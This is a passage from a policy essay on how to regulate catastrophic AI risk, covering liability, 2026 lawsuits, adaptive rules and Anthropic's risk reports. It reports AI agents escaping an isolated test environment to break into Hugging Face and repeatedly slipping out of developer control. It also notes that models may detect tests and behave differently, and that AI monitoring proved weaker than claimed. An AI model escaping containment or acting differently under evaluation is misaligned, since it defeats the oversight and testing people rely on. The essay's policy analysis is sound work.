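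Dickinson finds evidence for this imbalance at the US Food and Drug Administration. If the agency approves a drug that turns out to be harmful, the public blames it. If it delays a good drug, the people who die for lack of it do not know that the drug would have saved them. Its staff therefore have a personal reason to be too cautious, and officials who licensed AI models would probably have the same reason. But the imbalance can also encourage too little caution, because the victims of a future catastrophe are as invisible as the patients waiting for a drug, and a legislator gets little credit for saving them.

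Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, reaches a similar position using an idea from finance. A company that owns an empty site can build on it now or wait to see what happens to demand. The right to decide later is called a real option, and it is worth something even if the company never builds. Rinehart argues that a regulator also holds such an option, so a rule should bring enough benefit to make up for the flexibility the regulator gives up by acting now. Waiting also has costs for companies. Rinehart notes that they often ask for regulation because one clear federal law can be cheaper than fifty state laws or years of litigation.

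Waiting to regulate is worthwhile only if the regulator learns something in the meantime and can still act on it. Biased lending easily meets both conditions, because complaints accumulate and lenders can change their models. After an irreversible catastrophe, however, it is too late for the regulator to use what it has learned. Publishing a model for anyone to download creates the same problem on a smaller scale, because no later law can recall every copy. In formal economic models, the value of waiting also depends on which mistakes are harder to undo.

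Rinehart argues that the federal government, not the states, should deal with extreme risks, and that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention". No one can prevent a danger without noticing it first, but detection requires someone to be looking and is useful only when there is time to respond. Companies will not always look hard enough, or tell the government what they find, unless the law requires it. This argument for waiting therefore supports some ex ante duties to monitor models and report accidents. Dickinson and Frazier go a little further and accept targeted, temporary statutes for "truly novel, systemic risks".

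### How far a lawsuit can deter a catastrophe

Permissionless innovation relies on the fear of later lawsuits to keep developers careful. That fear is weaker for a judgment-proof company, which could not pay the full damages, but it still has some effect. Suppose a developer with $50 billion in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing a disaster that does $10 trillion in damage. Its expected liability is $500 million a year, which is 1% of the $50 billion a court could collect.

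Suppose the company can choose between two safety programmes. The basic one costs $100 million a year and halves the chance of disaster. The thorough one costs $1.1 billion a year and cuts the chance to a tenth of its original level.

| Safety programme | Yearly cost | Yearly chance of disaster | Expected harm to everyone | Company's expected bill | Company's total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
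| None | $0 | 1% | $100 billion | $500 million | $500 million |
| Basic | $100 million | 0.5% | $50 billion | $250 million | $350 million |
| Thorough | $1.1 billion | 0.1% | $10 billion | $50 million | $1.15 billion |

The company will choose the basic programme because that minimises its total cost, so liability has done some good. Moving to the thorough programme would cost another $1 billion a year and prevent $40 billion of expected harm, but the company will not do it, because its own expected liability would fall by only $200 million. The company would need about $250 billion at stake for the thorough programme to pay for itself. The largest technology companies have that much to lose, though any of them could put its riskiest work in a subsidiary that owns very little.

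The example leaves out some reasons for caution unrelated to courts, such as an executive's wish not to die in the disaster. It also assumes that everyone knows the probabilities, which nobody does. A company that underestimates the danger will spend even less on preventing it.

Strict liability would fix part of this problem. The table assumes that victims always win. If they could prove fault only one time in three, the basic programme would save the company about $83 million a year, which is less than it costs, so the company would adopt neither programme. Removing the need to prove fault would make the basic programme worthwhile again. The company still wouldn't adopt the thorough one, because a bankrupt company pays no more under strict liability than under negligence.

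Compulsory insurance would raise the amount victims could collect. The thorough programme would be worthwhile for this company only if it had about $200 billion of cover and its insurer charged less when it took more care. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* treated roughly $20 billion as feasible. With that much cover, the thorough programme would save the company $280 million a year, far less than the extra $1 billion it costs. According to a lawsuit described in *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone* (Athrappully, 2026), Anthropic told the US Securities and Exchange Commission in November 2026 that even the whole insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident.

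Weil's proposal of punitive damages for near misses is more promising, because it collects money while the company can still pay. Suppose the carelessness that could cause the disaster also causes minor accidents, about once every ten years under the basic programme and once every fifty under the thorough one. A penalty of just over $10 billion for each minor accident would then be enough to make the company choose the thorough programme, and the company could afford to pay it.

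Existing law probably would not allow such a penalty. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of the victim's compensation would be constitutional. A $10 billion penalty would therefore require an accident that caused more than $1 billion in damage, and a near miss usually causes much less. Legislators could create a special fine instead, but that would be a new law for AI. Heavy penalties would also give companies a reason to hide their minor accidents.

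### The lawsuits of November 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from an environment that was supposed to be isolated and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Supporters of relying on general law need courts to handle near misses like this one well.

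California sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* relies on two bodies of law that do not mention AI. The first is the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control while knowing its safeguards were inadequate. The second is public nuisance law, which covers conduct that harms a community or a considerable number of people. The complaint calls a break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade and still tested dangerous models in a flawed environment.

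California wants injunctions, the return of any money gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, and a penalty of $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. If a court counted 80 violations by each of the two OpenAI entities in the suit, the penalties would total $400,000, which is too little to be a deterrent. A court might instead count each misled customer as a violation. The injunction probably matters more, because it would make OpenAI install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026).

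OpenAI replied that it had strengthened its safeguards and that the suit appeared to single it out over a problem every major AI laboratory had identified (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Whether or not being singled out is a good defence, an order against OpenAI would not bind its competitors, who might need to change their testing just as much. By mid-November no court had ruled on California's claims.

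If the state wins, Dickinson will be able to say that existing law covered a new kind of accident without new legislation. The complaint is less encouraging about detection. It alleges that OpenAI learned of the break-in only days later, when Hugging Face told it, and that the company answered the state's subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. Dickinson and Frazier argue that one strength of litigation is that it uncovers facts. It may well do so here, but the state was still asking for them four months after the attack.

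The plaintiffs in the other suit want a court to act before the harm they fear occurs. On 12 November, the nonprofits Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative, the Alliance for Secure AI and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division, also in San Francisco. Using the same Unfair Competition Law, they argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance and violating California's policies on safe AI development and computer security. They also cite a state law that stops a developer from arguing in its defense that its AI acted autonomously, so the case is not purely a test of general law. Athrappully reports that they want an immediate order barring each company from developing or deploying any system more capable than its best current model.

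Their first difficulty, a common one, is showing an injury. Private plaintiffs can sue under California's Unfair Competition Law only if they have lost money or property. The nonprofits say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with threats from AI, according to Boston 25 News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*. This may be enough, since the California Supreme Court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023. Their standing would then rest on the diverted resources, even though the case is about human extinction. In mid-November the suit was only days old, and the court had not yet ruled.

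The order would be hard to write. A judge would have to decide what makes one model more capable than another, how long the freeze should last, and whether the danger outweighs the medicines and other benefits that people would lose. Dickinson thinks legislators know too little to answer these questions, and a judge has a smaller staff than a legislature. Under Thierer's principle, the judge would refuse the order until the companies had done the harm that the plaintiffs are trying to prevent.

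Still, there is some sign that litigation can slow a frontier developer. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) reports that Florida sued OpenAI in June for negligence, strict liability, fraud and public nuisance, among other claims. In September the state asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division* reports that OpenAI then said it had paused training its most capable models until it had more safeguards. The July break-in had already given the company reasons to pause, so the lawsuit may not have caused the pause. Florida's motion was still pending in November. If the judge grants it, OpenAI will need outside oversight to develop new models, which is close to the licensing that supporters of general law hoped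 to avoid.

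## The case for regulating present uses and building resilience

Some critics of licensing want legislators to act now on harms that people can already document, such as biased hiring tools and faked sexual images, and to make society better able to withstand shocks from any source. Legislators can do this without forecasting how capable AI will become, but the approach depends on society having time to respond when something new goes wrong. Events in 2026 have made it less certain that society will have that time.

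### Safety rules and media rules

The legal scholar Gilad Abiri argues in *Generative AI as Digital Media* (2025) that chatbots are the next step after search engines and social media. In each case, a few global companies use algorithms and huge amounts of data to shape what people read. Abiri thinks risk regulation works well for dangers that officials can measure, including biased decisions and threats to national security and public health. But preventing disasters doesn't make a source of information trustworthy. Abiri would therefore keep risk regulation for measurable dangers and add separate rules adapted from proposals for social media.

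On the safety track, the developer of a general-purpose model such as Claude Opus 4 would test whether the model helps people build weapons or treats job applicants unfairly, and would fix any problems it found. On the media track, the developer would have further duties because people ask the model about politics and the news. Abiri borrows one of these duties from the legal scholar Jack Balkin, who thinks companies that hold personal information should owe their users loyalty, as doctors and lawyers do. Governments could help competitors enter the market and protect companies from lawsuits only if they behave responsibly. Local newspapers, universities and charities would help write and apply the rules on content, since a word that is a slur in one country may be harmless in another.

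Abiri uses a thought experiment to show why safety rules aren't enough. If the EU classed ordinary chatbots as high-risk under the AI Act, developers would have to check their training data for bias, but they could still make money by steering users towards advertisers. Someone who asked how to cook dandan noodles might get sponsored links to a noodle maker. The cost of complying with the Act might even make advertising more attractive. Abiri thinks the EU's Digital Services Act is a better model, because it places the heaviest duties on the largest online platforms and makes them assess their effects on society every year. It probably didn't cover chatbots when Abiri was writing, because it deals with services that carry other people's content.

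The media track directly addresses the slow loss of public trust that Kasirzadeh describes as part of the accumulative route to catastrophe. But parts of it could worsen the private echo chambers that Abiri fears chatbots will create for each user. Companies that compete to give people what they want may flatter them more, and a model that learns to argue the way a community argues may never challenge that community. Legislators would also struggle to tell whether the rules were working, because trust is hard to measure.

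### Regulating uses, with an exception

Laws that select AI models by the computation used to train them miss some harmful models and cover some harmless ones, according to Wang and colleagues. A cheap bot that spreads false information falls below the threshold, while a climate model may exceed it. Companies can also change their methods to escape a rule that targets a particular technology. EU law restricts crops altered with recombinant DNA, a way of splicing genes together, so seed producers turned to chemicals and radiation that cause random mutations. The resulting crops may be at least as risky as the restricted ones. A rule based on a crop's effects on health and the environment could have covered both kinds.

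Wang and colleagues would allow rules about the technology itself only as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Rules about uses are demonstrably impractical.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh the harm it does.

Regulators could, for example, require image generators to block sexual images of real people. Anyone can make such images cheaply and in large numbers, and they are hard to find and remove afterwards.

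An engineered pandemic is a stronger candidate, and Wang and colleagues accept that the danger of catastrophic misuse calls for rules about the technology. They compare such misuse to a nuclear meltdown, which is so severe and irreversible that governments control reactors and nuclear material directly.

Rules about uses can also work before an attack. Wang and colleagues trace a "risk chain" that runs from the attacker's intention, through the design of a pathogen, to growing, testing and releasing it. Even with a model's help, an attacker needs materials, equipment and time. Governments can screen orders for biological materials and license laboratories whether or not AI is involved. AI could weaken these barriers by merging several steps into one, making the work faster and cheaper, or designing a weapon from ingredients that nobody controls. The last would be the most serious problem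 for the law, because screening can't catch an order for something that isn't on the list. If tests showed that models could design such a weapon, rules about uses would be impractical, and governments would have good reason to regulate the models.

Whether the benefits outweigh the harm depends on the rule. A filter that blocks requests for help making viruses more contagious would hinder some legitimate researchers, while a licence for every large model would affect everyone who uses one.

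Cyberattacks fit the exception less well. Criminals ignore laws against hacking, and after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, few people could call the danger implausible. But engineers can use the same models as attackers to find flaws and fix them, so a rule that removes this ability would also take it away from defenders. Giving only defenders access for a short period would be easier to justify than a ban.

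### Why slow adoption might leave time to respond

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, explains why society might have time to deal with AI's effects as they appear. By "normal" they mean comparable to electricity or the internet, which changed the world over decades while people stayed in control. After researchers invent better AI methods, companies must turn the methods into products, and people must learn to use them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that these later stages are slow however fast the methods improve.

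Safety is one reason organisations adopt AI slowly. The software company Epic's tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in internal tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It had learned partly from whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do when they suspect sepsis. Organisations also have to change how they work. Factories gained little from electricity for decades, until their owners redesigned the buildings around production lines and trained workers differently. Generative AI looked similar in August 2024, when 40% of American adults used it but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

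Slow adoption lets regulators learn from failures that a society can survive. Automated trading probably contributed to the Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden fall in US share prices, and regulators responded with circuit breakers that pause trading.

For catastrophic risks, Narayanan and Kapoor rely on resilience, which means preparing before a shock so that it does less damage. Many of the measures they suggest would be useful however AI develops. Governments could hire more technical experts, build early warning systems, protect whistleblowers and support a free press. Existing defences against bioterrorism, such as limits on who can buy dangerous materials, also work against terrorists who use AI.

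Narayanan and Kapoor reject nonproliferation, which means restricting who has powerful AI through licences, export controls or bans on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Many organisations already know how to build capable models, and the cost keeps falling, so enforcement would have to become increasingly intrusive. Nonproliferation could also make society more fragile, because even more products would share the flaws of a few permitted models. If someone steals a model, a government that relied on keeping it secret may have no other defence ready.

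Kolt, Narayanan and Kapoor agree that nobody has reliable probabilities for an AI catastrophe. Kolt would therefore guard against the worst case. Narayanan and Kapoor think a government needs more than a disputed fear to justify limiting what people may build. They prefer policies that help, or at least do no harm, if the assumptions behind them turn out to be wrong. Their own policies have to meet that standard too, including if AI causes harm faster than they expect.

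### What a few months' delay is worth

In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Derek Thompson (2026) asked whether AI is a normal technology. He accepted that its economic effects had been slow but worried about cyberattacks and biological weapons. Kapoor and Narayanan's reply, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), acknowledged that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. Their argument about misuse therefore depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability and on how well society prepares, rather than on slow adoption, the best-known part of their thesis.

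Kapoor and Narayanan also allow some restrictions. They consider a government measure more "extraordinary" the more it acts on predicted harm, burdens people who didn't cause the harm, or bypasses normal lawmaking. Voluntary tests before release rank low on this scale and could give defenders time to prepare. But they think publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best ones, so restrictions can't give defenders much more time than that. They would put more effort into screening orders for synthetic DNA, paying people who report software flaws, and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their defences.

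Invented numbers can illustrate how much a few months might matter. Suppose one person a year tries to buy the materials for a biological weapon, and this rises to three a year once capable models are freely available. Restricting models delays the rise by six months. Once screening is running, it stops nine attempts in ten.

| Policy | Successful purchases in five years |
|---|---|
| No action | 15 |
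| Six-month restriction | 14 |
| Screening that starts after two years | 6.9 |
| The same screening, plus the restriction | 5.9 |
| Screening that starts after six months | 2.9 |
| The same screening, plus the restriction | 1.9 |

Screening prevents many more purchases than the restriction does, as Kapoor and Narayanan would expect. The restriction prevents one purchase in each case, which is about 7% of the total if the government does nothing else, but about 35% if it starts screening within six months. A delay therefore helps most when the government uses it to prepare. The table also shows the limits of resilience, because if a single purchase could lead to millions of deaths, 1.9 purchases in five years is far too many.

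### How the argument held up in 2026

Economic evidence from 2026 mostly fits the claim that AI adoption is slow. Thompson agreed in May that US growth was average, that unemployment was below 5% and that even some jobs that had seemed vulnerable to AI were growing. Some figures suggest faster adoption. In *The AI Race Will Be Won By Countries That Can Recover*, Mukkamala reports that the US Food and Drug Administration has authorised more than 1,600 medical devices that use AI, and that about 81% of North American utilities use AI-related technology. But Mukkamala runs a security company, and these figures don't measure how heavily anyone relies on AI.

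Software is an exception. In a keynote published as *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) said that the need to adapt had reached software engineers and AI researchers first. By October the amount of code written at Anthropic was growing exponentially, according to the newsletter *AI #190*. This exception matters because Narayanan now says the thesis holds "unless and until" there is a break with the past, such as AI systems beginning to improve themselves. That break would probably happen inside the companies where adoption is already fastest. Narayanan takes the possibility seriously but doubts that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. In a 2026 interview, Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary*, Narayanan still expected the effects of AI to take decades.

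Security has changed faster than the economy. *AI #190* describes how, in October, a group used ChatGPT to build a full attack on Google's Chrome browser in six days, then claimed a $250,000 reward for reporting it. Kapoor and Narayanan could fairly count this as a success for resilience, since the reward gave the group a reason to report the flaws. Later that month, *AI #192* noted that there had been no major damage because people testing defences had carried out most of the important recent hacks, but it warned that this luck would not last. *AI #197* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that by December, US security agencies and eight large technology companies were urging a rapid switch to post-quantum cryptography, which should withstand attacks by quantum computers.

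That switch points to a problem with relying on resilience, which is that organisations have to adopt defences too. A hospital that takes years to adopt a diagnostic tool may also take years to replace its encryption, while an attacker can use a new model the day it comes out. Moving faster also has risks. Cyber incidents rose again in November, and operators blamed many of them on hurried repairs or on AI overloading their systems, though Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI #195*, sounded sceptical of their assurances that no attack was involved.

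Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that the US government is poor at building resilience, which requires new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies. A president acting alone, by contrast, can restrict a few companies. They would rather improve ordinary policymaking than rely on emergency powers. That is a sensible long-term aim, but if a dangerous model appears before policymaking has improved, restrictions may be the government's only option.

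Some AI systems may also cause harm before anyone adopts them. The original essay assumed that AI's risks come mainly from deployment, and that organisations will test a system on minor tasks before trusting it with important ones. The agents that broke into Hugging Face were still in testing at OpenAI, so cautious customers could not have prevented the attack. Rules about uses would not have covered it either, unless they counted testing as a use.

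Another critic objects in *AI is not normal technology* that AI could be unlike earlier technologies even if its effects are gradual at first. But the critic thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policy conclusions may still be right, because strong defences matter even more if AI is abnormal.

### Where present and future concerns meet

Tokson, Arbel and Lin (2024), in *The False Choice in the Debate Over Artificial Intelligence Regulation*, argue that legislators can address both present and future harms. Legislators can amend a law on present harms to cover new dangers, which is easier than writing a new one. Fear of catastrophe can also win support for rules that protect people from discrimination and invasions of privacy. They give the example of red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. The same tests can reveal both whether the model produces abusive text and whether it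 gives out dangerous information.

Much of this is compatible with the view that AI is a normal technology. A review in Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, points out that Narayanan and Kapoor's argument does not extend to laws on current harms such as deepfakes and misinformation. But Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that compromise will work everywhere, because some defences against a superhuman AI would make ordinary abuses of power more likely.

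Mandatory incident reporting serves both aims. If AI spreads slowly, regulators will learn from the reports which uses are hurting people and need new rules. If a sudden disaster is possible, reports of near misses may be the only warning. The requirement would have to include monitoring, since OpenAI allegedly failed to notice a break-in by its own agents.

Laws on present harms might discourage open-source development, which Tokson and colleagues see as an advantage because such development is hard to regulate. Narayanan and Kapoor, by contrast, want more models released with open weights, because this spreads power more widely, lets outsiders study the models and gives defenders good tools. They advise governments to proceed cautiously and be ready to change course if AI develops differently than expected. But governments can't undo a release, so they have to choose between leaving a few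 companies in control of the most powerful systems and accepting that they may discover a model's dangers too late.

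## The case for rules that change as evidence comes in

With adaptive rules, governments could put off deciding whether to restrict powerful models by specifying in advance what evidence would justify a restriction. Legislators who don't know whether AI will ever help a novice build a biological weapon can still require developers to test for that ability, and can impose duties that depend on the results. Such rules work only if the tests can detect the danger and someone is willing to act on the findings.

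### From a test to a penalty

An if-then commitment consists of a test of what a model can do, a result that acts as the trigger, and a safeguard that the developer must have in place once the trigger is met. Anthropic built its safety policy on such commitments in 2023. Anthropic (2026) says it wanted a way to handle risks that did not yet exist but could emerge quickly. For instance, if a model became good enough at biology to help someone make a weapon, stricter safeguards against misuse and theft would apply.

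If a legislature turned this into law, the developer would need a good test. Written questions are easy to administer, but Anthropic's models now pass most of the biology tests that the company can run quickly, and a pass does not prove that a beginner could do the laboratory work. The statute would therefore require a trial in which the developer recruits people with basic scientific training, gives half of them the model and the other half only the internet, and counts how many in each group complete a harmless version of the task. A gap of a set size between the two groups would trigger the rule.

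That size is hard to choose. Suppose 10% of people succeed without the model, a dangerous model raises this to 20%, and a harmless model leaves it at 10%.

| People in each group | Gap that triggers the safeguard | Chance of missing the dangerous model | Chance of flagging the harmless model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 percentage points | About 46% | About 1% |
| 100 | 5 percentage points | About 14% | About 14% |
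| 400 | 5 percentage points | About 2% | About 1% |

With 100 people in each group, the standard deviation of the gap for the dangerous model is √(0.1 × 0.9/100 + 0.2 × 0.8/100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. A trigger of 10 points therefore misses that model almost half the time. Lowering the trigger catches it more often but causes more false alarms. A larger trial reduces both errors but takes longer. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial whose results were still ambiguous, and it found that more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

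The statute could instead put the burden of proof on the developer, as Bengio and colleagues proposed. Anthropic moved toward this in October 2024, according to the change log in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), when it stopped relying on tests specified in advance and required a positive case that a model was well short of the threshold. Under such a rule, the safeguard applies when a trial is ambiguous, which is roughly what happened with Claude Opus 4. Whether this is reasonable depends partly on how disruptive the safeguard is. A filter on biology questions mainly inconveniences scientists. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a reply in which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, admits that biologists joke about how restrictive the company's filters are. A ban on releasing the model would be far more disruptive.

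Once the trigger is met, the developer must add the safeguard within a set time, such as 30 days. Legislators can describe safeguards precisely only for abilities that models are close to having. Anthropic defined its early safety levels in detail and left the later ones largely blank. It then found that a single company might be unable to meet the highest levels on its own. RAND, a research organisation, has described a security standard meant to stop the most capable state hackers, and considers it "currently not possible". A trigger that requires a safeguard nobody can build amounts to a ban, which gives the company a strong reason to dispute the test.

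Finally, a regulator has to enforce the rule. It might hire testers to try to get past the new filter, and block the release or fine the company if they succeed. The process can fail earlier if the developer does not try hard to draw out what its model can do, or uses the model inside the company for months before testing it. The model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which Anthropic expects to become more likely.

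### Reports, expiry dates and delegated standards

Governments can't write a sensible trigger for changing the rules without knowing what developers know. Reporting duties make companies disclose test results and accidents, and audit duties make them let an outsider check those disclosures. Legislators can impose both duties before deciding how dangerous AI is.

If a law has an expiry date, legislators must look at it again and renew it after a few years, or it lapses. This answers Dickinson's complaint that laws for new technologies outlive the conditions they were written for. But legislators can let a useful law lapse through neglect. The US Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015, which shielded companies from lawsuits when they shared information about cyberattacks, expired on 30 September 2025 because Congress had not renewed it in time.

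When a law meant to prevent rare catastrophes comes up for renewal, the absence of a catastrophe doesn't show whether the law worked. If no one has used AI to start an epidemic after five years, the law may have prevented it, or the danger may never have been real. It would be safer to put an expiry date on particular thresholds and safeguards, which go out of date, and to leave the reporting duties in force so that legislators have evidence when they review the rest.

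With delegated standards, a legislature states a broad duty and leaves the details to an agency or a standards body, which can revise them faster than the legislature can amend a statute. The EU has done this for the most capable general-purpose models. GovAI notes that a code of practice makes the AI Act's provisions on them concrete. But a technical committee may end up deciding how much risk the public should bear, a problem Kaminski raised about the Act's first draft.

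### What soft law can do without a statute

Gary Marchant, a law professor at Arizona State University, doubts that legislators will move fast enough even with these devices. In Carnegie Council's *Why Soft Law is the Best Way to Approach the Pacing Problem* (2021), he recalls that some people insisted 15 years earlier that only binding law could govern nanotechnology. When he wrote, the United States still had no law specific to it. Soft law, which includes guidelines, codes of conduct and private standards, is quicker to write and easier to abandon if it fails, and it can apply across borders.

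Soft law needs some source of pressure in place of enforcement by the courts. Marchant's best example is stem cell research, where the leading journals publish work only by scientists who follow agreed standards. An insurer can refuse to cover a company that ignores a code, and a court can treat an established code as the measure of reasonable care. Companies may also comply to avoid formal regulation, which is why Marchant thinks the guidelines on self-driving cars issued by more than a dozen governments have a chance of working.

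Most soft law for AI lacks such pressure. Marchant and Carlos Ignacio Gutierrez collected 634 programmes and found that about two-thirds had no public mechanism for ensuring that commitments were kept. Marchant also concedes that guidelines work best when companies gain from following them, and that following them may require AI companies to give up profits. This matters a great deal for catastrophic risks, because no journal or insurer can make a developer delay a model.

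Company safety policies are a large experiment in soft law, and they have had some of the success Marchant would predict. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months of Anthropic, and GovAI counts 11 other companies with one. The policies have been less successful at holding companies to their most expensive promises.

### How much evidence to demand

In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on frontier models, and called for practices "rooted in science and fact". Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had written to him that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. That year Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors argued in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* that legislators should require a high standard of evidence for risks before adopting "highly committal" policies.

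Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that regulation should come first, because without it much of the evidence will never appear. They point out that demands for more research have often served an industry's interests. In 1965, a cancer doctor told Congress to take no action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". In 1990, the physicist Fred Singer argued that climate science was too uncertain to justify drastic measures. Casper and colleagues print these remarks and part of the Lofgren letter side by side, without names, and invite readers to guess which is about AI. They also report that the Bommasani article did not disclose that five of its 17 authors, including Meta's vice-president of AI research, had ties to for-profit companies.

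The comparison with tobacco has limits. By 1965, smoking had been killing people for decades, and the industry was disputing existing evidence. Nobody has observed an AI catastrophe, and several AI companies themselves warn of one, whereas tobacco companies did not warn about cancer. The ozone layer, which Casper and colleagues also mention, is a closer match. Scientists predicted the damage before they detected it, and they looked for it because of that prediction.

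Their explanation for why the evidence is lopsided does not depend on the analogy. Companies choose what to reveal. After Bing Chat threatened some users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the problem without publishing a report on the cause. Researchers, like the regulators Kaminski describes, concentrate on what they can measure. A good record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986, and those successes made it easier for engineers to discount the warnings.

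Casper and colleagues distinguish between substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with AI, and process rules, which govern how they do it. A ban on a food ingredient is a substantive rule, while a nutrition label requirement is a process rule. Scientific ignorance can be a good reason to delay a ban, but it is a reason to require labels sooner, because they produce information and cost little. The distinction also matters for computing thresholds, which Wang and colleagues criticise as a poor guide to danger. A mistake is serious if exceeding the threshold triggers a ban, but it only creates some paperwork if the company has to register its model with the government.

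The paper sets out 15 process goals. Governments would set up institutes to study AI risks and would require developers to register their most capable models. Developers would also have to document:

- each model's intended uses, behaviour and scale
- their own risk assessments, and those of independent assessors
- their plans for reducing risks to society
- what happens after release
- their security measures, computing resources and shutdown procedures

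Regulators would see the full versions of these documents, and the public would see redacted ones. Courts could compare a company's documents with those of its competitors. The remaining goals are labels on AI-generated content, protection for whistleblowers and prompt reports of serious incidents.

Casper and colleagues checked seven jurisdictions against these goals in February 2025. Counting up their findings gives this picture:

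| Jurisdiction | Fully in place | Partly in place | Only proposed, in full or in part | Absent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 9 | 5 | 0 | 1 |
| China | 3 | 6 | 1 | 5 |
| South Korea | 3 | 5 | 0 | 7 |
| United States | 1 | 0 | 2 | 12 |
| Canada | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| United Kingdom | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| Brazil | 0 | 0 | 6 | 9 |

Canada, the UK and the US each had a government institute but no other measures in force. No jurisdiction let courts compare developers' documents. Allowing such comparisons may be more useful than it sounds, because it would raise the standard of care whenever one company improved its practices, without new legislation. However, the table records only which rules exist on paper, and it gives a shutdown document the same weight as an independent risk assessment. It also predates the frontier AI laws passed by American states.

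Casper and colleagues expect two objections. The first is that the goals would burden developers, and they answer that the leading companies have already promised to do much of this. The second is that the documents would lead to stricter rules or lawsuits. They reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, and that a democracy should not be protected from information. This is a good answer to the fear of regulation, but companies will still adjust what they write for fear of lawsuits. Lawyers already advise engineers to be careful about putting dangers in writing, since Ford and other companies have lost cases over their internal documents. A company legally required to keep records could still keep them vague.

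After the veto, Newsom asked a group of academics for advice. Their *California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (June 2025) came close to the position of Casper and colleagues, although one of the group's leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had co-written the 2024 article that Casper and colleagues attack. The report also drew lessons from tobacco and fossil fuels, and it recommended more transparency, outside assessment, whistleblower protection and incident reporting. It counted well-founded predictions as evidence, because people can know what a nuclear weapon would do without watching one explode. Bommasani and colleagues, again including Li, then argued in *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (*Science*, 2025) that policy should help to produce evidence as well as respond to it. They wanted incentives for testing before release and legal protection for outside researchers.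 Little dispute remained over process rules, but people still disagree about how strong the evidence must be before a government may stop a company from releasing a model.

### What Anthropic's risk reports revealed

Disclosure helps only if a company's reports would look different if the danger were greater. METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do, examined this at Anthropic several times in 2026. Anthropic now publishes a report on the catastrophic risks from its models every three to six months. Its February report rated the risk from AI automating research as very low. METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion.

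Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) discusses misalignment, in which a model pursues goals its developers did not intend. Anthropic considers it unlikely that its models have strong hidden abilities, and very unlikely that they have severe and pervasive misalignment that nobody has noticed. If some misalignment did exist, the company thinks its safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe.

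In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the METR researchers Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk in July had been low. They based this best guess mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's training or safeguards. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic kept out of the public version also led them to think that the company's monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

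Jurkovic and colleagues could not verify much of this because they worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto their review or cut parts of it. It did neither, and its comments led only to minor changes. Readers can therefore have some confidence that the review reflects METR's views, but less confidence that METR saw everything that mattered.

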